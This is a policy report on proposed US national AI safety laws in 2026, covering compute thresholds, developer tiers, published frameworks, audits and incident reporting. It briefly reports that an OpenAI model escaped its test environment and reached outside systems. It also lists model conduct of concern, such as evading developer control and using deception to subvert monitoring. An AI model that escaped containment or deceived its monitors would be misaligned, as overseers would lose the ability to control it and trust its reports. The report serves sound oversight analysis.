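# Proposed national AI safety plans: whom they cover and how they would be enforced

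## The plans and the laws they build on

National AI safety plans are proposals for laws that would make the developers of the most capable AI models assess, disclose and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. In the United States, members of Congress and two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, put forward several such plans between June and December 2026. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of them, and no federal statute imposed safety duties on the developers of these models.

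Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted law as of 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none yet enacted. The White House reviews new models on a nominally voluntary basis.

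Federal interest in AI safety grew quickly during 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In July an OpenAI model broke out of the company's test environment and reached outside systems. Representative Erin Houchin, in a release from Lori Trahan's office, called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". In September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks from their employers' products.

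The plans' sponsors describe the underlying problem as self-regulation, in which companies decide for themselves which dangers to test for, how much risk to accept and what to tell anyone else. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies went further, claiming that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026). That claim is too strong for the companies that California law already requires to publish safety documents, although those documents are largely self-reported.

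### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply before anyone has measured what a new model can do. California's law and the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill of July 2026, both use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. The model must also be a "foundation model", meaning it was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many distinct tasks.

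The same text defines catastrophic risk, the harm that nearly all the duties in the bill concern. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
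- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that people can readily find elsewhere does not count, and neither does lawful activity of the federal government.

This is a narrow idea of safety. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) notes a similar focus. The plan omits privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses, although such harms drive most AI regulation. Khan considers the choice defensible, because the gravest outcomes fall within the plan's focus, and also convenient for developers, because it moves much of the burden to government.

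A safety framework ("frontier AI framework" in the FRONTIER Act) is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The major developers had published such documents before Congress took up the subject, which is one reason legislators found the duty easy to write.

Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

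### The state laws used as templates

California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and issue a report on each new frontier model before release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect employees who raise concerns. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties. Brookings considers much of the law a codification of what the major companies already claimed to do. Anthropic endorsed the final version of the bill.

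New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act a few months earlier, in June 2025, with much heavier penalties than California's. The version the state later enacted was closer to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York law with those of California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

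Illinois legislators passed SB 315 shortly before the first federal plans appeared in June 2026. It keeps the duties to publish and report, and it adds outside audits to provide evidence beyond a company's own word that it follows its framework.

OpenAI's plan presents the three laws as an "emerging consensus" that Congress should adopt for the whole country, an approach the company calls reverse federalism. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the main House bills, took a similar approach. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes her June draft as turning the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards.

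The states agree on the kinds of duty a developer should have, but Khan objects that the existing building blocks, including the state laws, the European Union's code of practice and the companies' voluntary commitments, do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Merging them would take substantial drafting. SB 53 also offers no template for the most contested federal idea, the power to stop a model, because California chose disclosure over direct limits on development.

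### Outlines, discussion drafts and introduced bills

The federal plans differ a good deal in legal standing, though news reports often call them all "bills". Some are only outlines, which summarize what the sponsors intend without giving statutory wording. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking input on the text. Nobody can tell from an outline how a court would interpret a duty or exactly which companies would owe it.

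A discussion draft contains statutory language that its drafters have circulated for comment but not filed with Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), from June of that year, is one such draft. Its first page has the label "discussion draft," and the spaces for the bill number and the statement of purpose are blank.

The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, when the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Introduction is an early step, because a bill normally still needs committee approval, then a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate before it reaches the president. A company's blueprint does not enter this process unless a member of Congress takes it up.

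### The federal plans

The oldest plan still under consideration is S. 2938, a September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. A year later, the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

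Three plans appeared within nine days in June 2026. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June. The company proposed national rules based on the state laws, a wider program of defenses against biological and cyber threats, and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Testing by CAISI before release would be mandatory, but Khan points out that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

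Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* puts its length at 269 pages, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy and international standards among the act's subjects. The frontier provisions would have required large developers to follow published safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, and would have displaced some state laws for three years.

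Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework followed on 10 June. Khan describes it as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. The two companies thus disagreed on whether a bad test result should have legal force.

Anthropic's position became less clear in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the company said the draft represents the June framework. It also reports that the bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage, a much narrower power than Khan found in the framework. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*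 (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic had then said it would revise the text.

Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier-model provisions out of the draft Great American AI Act and introduced them separately as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. It goes beyond the state templates in two ways, described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

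Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act the same week, after the OpenAI incident. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Solender emphasizes a different provision, which would require companies to build a human-activated off switch into their systems.

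Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating their own bill in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that its main elements were a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The House was preparing for a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that it would not act on AI before leaving. None of the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December came from the Senate talks.

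Those three bills took shape within two weeks. Trahan released revised FRONTIER provisions on 19 November, the day of the SAFE AI Act outline, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The SAFE sponsors released a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to a notice from Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require a license before any release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards, while Trahan's revision contains no binding federal standards. Hashim and colleagues,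 who favor strict regulation, rank the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. They measure strength by how far the government could intervene, so the ranking does not show which bill would work best or is most likely to pass.

| Date | Plan | Author | Status in early December 2026 | Main content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | S. 2938 | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced bill | Federal program to assess and monitor AI systems | Solender |
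| 2 June 2026 | Federal blueprint | OpenAI | Company proposal | State rules made national; mandatory testing without power to block | Khan |
| 4 June | Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft; frontier part became H.R. 9925 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | DLA Piper |
| 10 June | Advanced AI Framework | Anthropic | Company proposal; related draft bill under revision | Testing, with power to block or reverse deployment | Khan |
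| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Introduced bill, in committee | Published frameworks, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | LegiScan |
| July | AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D), Moran (R) | House bill, not passed | Power to shut down or restrict risky models | Baeza Garcia |
| Sept | Senate talks | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Draft under negotiation when last reported | Duty of care; power to block models | Stan |
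| 19 Nov | Revised FRONTIER provisions | Rep. Trahan (D) | Revised proposal | Licensed verifiers; stronger state laws survive | Hashim and colleagues |
| 19 Nov | SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Discussion draft since 2 Dec | Government evaluators and safety standards | Hashim and colleagues |
| 3 Dec | MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D) | Bill; introduction announced 3 Dec | License before release | Targeted News Service |

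Every bill in the table will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it by then. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it will have a new number and start over in committee. They will also face a different majority, since Democrats retake Congress in January. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately after enactment, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, most of its duties would not bind developers until the middle of 2028.

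## Which companies and models are covered

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Great American AI Act and Anthropic's framework, whether a company has duties depends on the training compute of its models and the company's size in dollars. The compute test is meant to identify models that could cause a catastrophe. The size tests exempt companies that could not easily pay for audits and paperwork. A company whose models all fall below the compute threshold has no duties, however capable those models are.

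The safety duties in these plans fall mainly on developers, and businesses that only use a model have none. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws make the same choice, whereas an earlier California bill, the defunct SB 1047, would also have bound companies that supply computing power. The main alternative is to regulate particular uses of AI, which its advocates say leaves developers free to experiment. Carnegie Endowment (2025) answered that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often are more so, though it saw serious objections to both.

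A company can apply a test based on training compute before anyone has measured the model. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), compute is also easy to quantify and detect, governments can deny people access to it, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. A model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, so compute is a reasonable stand-in for capability.

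The compute test also excludes most small companies, even without a money test. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, performs very roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers:

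- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This tier has no revenue or spending test. Its members report on their new models and on safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the preceding 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check that it does.
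- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It must also retain an IVO to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

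The revenue and AI spending thresholds are three-year totals. A company reaches the large tier with average revenue of about $17 million a year and average AI spending of about $333 million a year. For the very large tier, those averages are about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. Companies check their totals on the first day of every month, so a company that crosses a threshold moves up within weeks.

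"AI-related development expenditures" include spending on development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. This spending counts regardless of how a company books it, so a lab cannot lower its total by treating a cost as a long-term investment. The totals also include affiliates, so a company cannot stay under a threshold by splitting into smaller companies.

However, the affiliate definition seems to omit direct control. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary" or has a similar indirect relationship to it. American corporate law usually covers direct control as well. Read literally, the bill would count the revenue of a parent company that owns a lab indirectly, but not of one that owns it directly. This is probably a drafting error, and Congress could correct it with one word.

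### The June draft and Anthropic's framework

The Great American AI Act used the same 10^26 threshold but measured companies only by revenue, not spending. The frontier duties applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and those with more than $500 million counted as large. The state laws are stricter for small developers because, as FPF points out, they use a revenue test only to decide which developers count as large.

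The draft's lower tier would have covered few companies. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* concluded that basically every company was either "large" or not covered by the draft. Few companies with revenue between $50 million and $500 million train frontier models, because training one costs so much.

Anthropic (2026) chose a lower compute threshold and higher financial thresholds. Its framework has a single tier, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have more than $500 million in yearly revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

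Anthropic's revenue test counts only what a company earns from AI, while the FRONTIER Act counts gross revenue from all of a company's businesses, including a retailer's grocery sales.

### Four hypothetical developers

The table applies the three sets of tests to four invented companies. The lab without revenue spends its $12 billion evenly, at $4 billion a year. All of the rich firm's AI spending counts as research and development.

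| Developer | Largest model (operations) | Revenue | AI spending | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 3×10^26 | $10 billion a year | $15 billion a year | Very large tier | Large tier | Covered |
| Lab without revenue | 2×10^26 | None | $12 billion over three years | Lowest tier only | No duties | Covered, because of its spending |
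| Rich firm with an efficient model | 5×10^25 | $10 billion a year, mostly from other businesses | $2 billion a year | No duties | No duties | Covered, because of its spending |
| Small firm fine-tuning another company's model | 2×10^26 in the original, plus 10^24 of its own | $5 million a year | $3 million a year | Unclear: lowest tier or no duties | No duties | Not covered |

The plans agree only about the established lab. Anthropic's framework covers both companies that the House texts miss or mostly miss, and it clearly excludes the small firm. That does not make it stricter overall, because strictness also depends on what a plan requires of the developers it covers.

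### Labs without revenue

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but objects to requiring companies to meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as very large. A research-stage company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and still not qualify. King would let either test put a company in this top tier.

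The lab in the table also fails the $50 million revenue test for the large tier, so it drops two tiers. It would have to report on its models and incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against it. But it would not have to publish a safety framework, and no outsider would check its work. An IVO would examine the records of a competitor with the same model and spending but $6 billion in revenue.

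Such companies are plausible. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, set out to build superintelligence before selling any product, and investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. Still, few labs are likely to be in this position. A lab that releases almost any successful product will earn $50 million in three years, and one with a wealthy affiliate can reach the threshold through the affiliate's revenue. The bill also doesn't define "gross revenues". If interest counts, a lab with no customers and $1 billion in the bank earning 4 percent could pass $50 million in well under two years.

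A more common case may be a lab that has begun selling its models but still spends far more than it earns. With $3 billion in revenue and $15 billion in spending over 36 months, it would be in the large tier. An auditor would check whether it followed its own framework, but no IVO would judge whether the framework was good. King's amendment would move this lab to a higher tier.

The amendment has two weaknesses. It changes only the top tier, so a lab with no revenue and $4 billion in spending would stay at the bottom. It would also move a company into the top tier on revenue alone, so a bank or retailer with $5 billion in sales over three years would need an IVO once it trained one model above 10^26 operations, even if it spent only a few hundred million dollars on AI.

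Congress could avoid both problems by using a spending test alone at both upper tiers. Any frontier developer that spent $1 billion in three years would count as large, and any that spent $10 billion would count as very large. The usual reason for exempting small firms would not apply, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can pay for an audit. Letting either spending or revenue qualify a developer as large would be worse, because many ordinary start-ups earn $50 million in revenue over three years.

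### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, often to a narrower task. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The small firm in the table adds half a percent.

The FRONTIER Act may cover that firm, depending on how one reads two of its definitions together. The computing power counted for a frontier model includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On this wording, the original's 2×10^26 operations count toward the fine-tuned version, so it is also a frontier model, and the small firm that trained it would be a frontier developer. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold.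 A court could take this to mean that the firm must have used that much computing power itself, and the small firm used far less.

The summary from Lori Trahan's office does not settle the fine-tuning question. It applies the term to any entity that "has trained, or initiated training of" a frontier model, and it also adds later modifications to the original run. The June draft was clearer because it counted fine-tuning by "the developer of such model". It also excluded small firms through a $50 million revenue floor. The sponsors removed that floor to reach labs without revenue, which made the fine-tuning question matter for everyone else.

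One reason to want some coverage of small firms that fine-tune models is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards or strengthen a dangerous skill, which may make the firm's version riskier than the one the original developer tested. But broad coverage would impose federal reporting duties on a very large number of businesses, most of which adapt models for customer service or document review.

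The bill partly addresses the problem by requiring a new report from the original developer after a "substantial modification". This includes starting to offer fine-tuning or releasing a model's weights, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. However, that assessment cannot anticipate every modification that outsiders will make. Congress could add a rule that a company counts only the operations it performs itself, with an exception for anyone who knowingly removes protections against catastrophic misuse. This would exempt the small firm in the table.

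### More efficient training

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. How long a compute threshold stays useful depends on which end of that range is closer to the truth.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the rich firm in the table could reach the same capability with 5×10^25 operations in about eight months, and the requirement would fall to Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 in about two years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, those times would be about two months and seven months.

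This matters less if a plan is meant to monitor whichever models are currently the most capable. The leading labs also use efficient methods and tend to spend the savings on stronger models, so the top models may remain above 10^26. But it matters a great deal if the plan is meant to prevent a particular harm, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous when more capable models exist.

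The FRONTIER Act adopts the second purpose. It directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. The Under Secretary must take account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. But the same provision lets the Under Secretary only "increase" the thresholds. They must be reviewed at least every two years, but only to determine whether an increase is warranted. If the evidence supported a lower threshold, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but would have to wait for Congress to act.

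There is some sense in letting an official raise the threshold but not lower it. As chips become cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, including models well behind the leaders. Raising the threshold would release those companies from duties that no longer fit them. Barring the official from lowering it means that federal regulation cannot be extended to new companies without a vote in Congress. King accepts the need for flexibility but thinks the threshold should be adjustable in both directions, because it is unsafe to assume that progress will always come from bigger training runs.

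King's position is better, given the standard the bill itself sets. The bill's existing safeguards would work equally well if officials lowered the threshold. Officials would have to invite public comment, and a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Anthropic's framework also calls for procedural and judicial limits on the agency's discretion. The June draft was more cautious and would have CAISI's director recommend each year, beginning by January 2028, whether to update key definitions.

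Even with a power to raise or lower the threshold, a review every two years may be too slow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 15 over the two years between reviews and the 180 days before a new threshold takes effect. Yearly reviews, as in Anthropic's framework, would shorten the lag but not remove it.

More efficient training could also exempt some models made by companies that the bill already covers. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, and the definition of a frontier model depends on compute. If the established lab released a new model that took 8×10^25 operations to train and outperformed its older ones, the lab would remain in the top tier, but the new model would not be a frontier model. The lab would not have to include it in the framework or publish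 a report on it.

### Computing that the thresholds do not count

Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified earlier: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computing power when the model answers a request (inference). None of the threshold regimes the paper compares attaches a duty to inference computing.

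*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the example of a model trained efficiently with 10^24 operations, which would normally use about 10^11 operations to answer a request. Its developer could raise the operations per request to 10^14, a thousandfold increase, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts, without changing the training total.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that using more computing to run a model could make one below a threshold as powerful as those above it, which would threaten the whole threshold approach. It also noted that many of the techniques for doing this stop bringing gains beyond a certain amount of computing. That limit may weaken as developers train models to make good use of long reasoning. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in the reinforcement learning that produces this skill,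 but the amount may be small. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that such training can improve performance significantly with very little computing.

One response is to count inference compute, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* considers prudent. A developer's total inference compute would be a poor measure because it mostly reflects the number of customers. The amount used per request is a better indicator of capability, but users and outside companies can change it after release, so a developer could not know in advance whether its model would exceed the threshold.

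*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second threshold instead, perhaps at 10^24 operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. At the chip prices used above, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million, which many start-ups and some university groups could afford. Without a financial test, the lower threshold would cover the small developers that legislators have tried to exempt.

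Model expansion, in which a developer builds a larger model from a smaller trained one, calls for a less drastic change. *Defending Compute Thresholds* estimates that expansion saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute and recommends a US threshold of 5×10^25 operations for models made this way. That would cover a model that matches one at the usual threshold with up to half the compute saved. A developer that saved 76 percent would need only 2.4×10^25 operations, so its model would still fall below the lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act reduces the problem by adding the operations of the original run to those of later modifications.

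Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to cover. The small model keeps much of the large one's performance, but the bill's count does not expressly include the operations that went into the large model. A company could therefore distill a capable model from one that took 10^27 operations to train and argue that the result is far below the threshold.

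### Capability tests and small firms

The most direct remedy is to test what a model can do. King proposes also counting a model as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of a set of rigorous benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. According to Anthropic's framework, a capability threshold may make sense over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. An earlier Anthropic framework already included evaluation performance in its criteria, along with computing power, computing cost, revenue and research spending.

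Such a test would cover the rich firm's efficient model and a strong distilled one. But a model can be scored only after training, so a company could not know before training whether it has duties. Someone would also have to test models that no plan yet covers, and developers would have a reason to make a model score just under the threshold. Scores also depend on how much inference the tester allows, so the Commerce Department would have to set the test conditions along with the threshold.

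Compute can still serve as a first screen, as *Beyond Training* recommends. Congress could keep full duties for models above 10^26 operations and require only a capability test for those between 10^25 and 10^26. The full duties would also apply to any tested model that did well on the dangerous tasks. The rich firm in the table would have to test its model but would have no further duties if the model proved harmless.

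The case for exempting small firms is strongest for duties with a high fixed cost, such as a yearly audit. In 2025 a committee of the California Assembly added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53's definition of a large developer "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the enacted law sets the threshold at $500 million. Revenue shows what a company can afford, but it is a weak guide to how dangerous its model is. A small firm with a dangerous model poses the same risk to the public as a large firm with one, and may have fewer people working on safety.

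This is a reason to apply money tests to the expensive duties and not to the cheap ones, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act works. That arrangement would be harder to maintain if the compute threshold were lower. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at the same chip prices. A well-funded start-up could afford that, and the bill's lowest tier has no money test to exclude such a company. Anthropic's framework avoids this problem with its $500 million and $1 billion tests, but they completely exempt every smaller company, even one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

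## What developers must publish and report

Under the FRONTIER Act, covered developers would publish some documents and send others only to the government. In addition to the safety framework and the reports on new models and incidents, large developers would file an ownership statement and send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Anthropic proposes similar documents, plus a public risk report every six months.

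### The definition of catastrophic risk

Most of these documents cover only catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines this as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime without oversight or evades control.

The definition in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers harm to which a model materially contributes, even if the model is not the only cause. The risk can arise from storing a model as well as from using it, so a developer would have to consider what a thief could do with weights it never released. Harm to intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of shares does not.

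The exclusion for information that people can find elsewhere applies only if the other source is not a foundation model, so a developer could not excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. The bill also has exclusions for lawful federal activity and for harm from a model combined with other software when the model's own contribution was not material.

The June draft did not require losses to come from a single incident, so losses from many events could be added together. But its list of weapons did not include cyber weapons.

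### The safety framework

A large frontier developer would have to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that applies to all its frontier models. The deadline is one year after enactment or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The framework must explain how the developer:

- sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests each model against them
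- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally
- has a third party assess the risk of crossing the thresholds and the effectiveness of the safeguards
- protects nonpublic weights from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- draws on widely accepted standards, updates the framework and makes sure that its own staff carry it out

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish a justification. The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives also required it to publish the changed framework within the same 30 days. The FRONTIER Act does not state this requirement, although the general duty to publish a framework probably covers the new version.

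Anthropic would organize the framework around four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen any of the other three. Naming the risks makes companies' frameworks easier to compare, because they all have to cover the same subjects, but the list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. Each company would also name the officer responsible for its framework and certify every year that it had complied. The FRONTIER Act relies on an outside audit instead of a certificate.

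### Reports on models

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to provide a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of it is product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The safety part covers the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, and any role third parties played.

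This leaves a gap in the lowest tier, where developers must publish the report but need not have a framework. A developer without one could list its model's languages and truthfully report no risk assessments. Congress could fix this by requiring every developer that trains a frontier model from scratch to assess it before release, since a company that has spent about $140 million on a training run can afford the tests.

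A developer may delay the report if it releases a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security, but it must still give the report to the Under Secretary by the time of release.

Anthropic's version of this document is the system card. A developer would have to publish one only when it puts a model on general release and the model either is materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four risk areas or has materially weaker safeguards. This avoids paperwork for minor updates. But the developer would decide what counts as material, and a release to selected customers would not require a card.

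The six-monthly risk report would cover a developer's models together, describing their dangerous capabilities, how those capabilities could lead to harm, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It would include models the company uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it offers to customers. Anthropic says the public version should let a reader reach a conclusion about the overall level of risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information.

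A regular report is a useful addition because developers and users keep discovering what a model can do after its release. The FRONTIER Act's nearest equivalent is the summary of risks from internal use, which large developers would normally send to the Under Secretary every three months. The bill does not require anyone to publish it.

Both plans rely on developers knowing how to measure these risks. Khan objects that the evaluations and comparable transparency reports in OpenAI's blueprint require methods that do not yet exist. The objection also applies here, because if two labs test for the same danger with different tasks and amounts of effort, readers cannot tell from their reports which model is more dangerous.

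### Who sees the documents

| Document under the FRONTIER Act | Who produces it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed yearly | Public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | At or before release | Public, with redactions |
| Compliance audit report | Outside auditor, for large developers | Yearly | Public, with redactions |
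| Ownership statement | Large developers | Yearly, and after changes | Under Secretary, who publishes a list of the developers that filed |
| Summary of internal risks | Large developers | Every three months, or as agreed | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in |

The ownership statement would list everyone who holds at least 5 percent of a private company or at least 50 percent of a publicly traded one. A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file.

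Before publishing a document, a developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with the law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

After the June draft, the sponsors added the unredacted copy and a new ground for redaction, the protection of risk-prevention mechanisms. The copy is a clear improvement because it lets the government check what the public cannot see. The new ground is more worrying, because a safety framework consists largely of risk-prevention mechanisms. A developer has good reason to hide exactly how it filters questions about pathogens, but it could use the same ground to redact nearly everything it says about safeguards.

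The bill lets officials ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction in an IVO's report that they consider too broad. It has no such procedure for frameworks and transparency reports, although the Under Secretary may issue rules on how developers justify redactions. Anthropic's plan would allow redactions in public documents "only as necessary" and have an outside evaluator comment publicly on the redactions in the risk report.

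### Critical safety incidents

The FRONTIER Act requires a report on four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior

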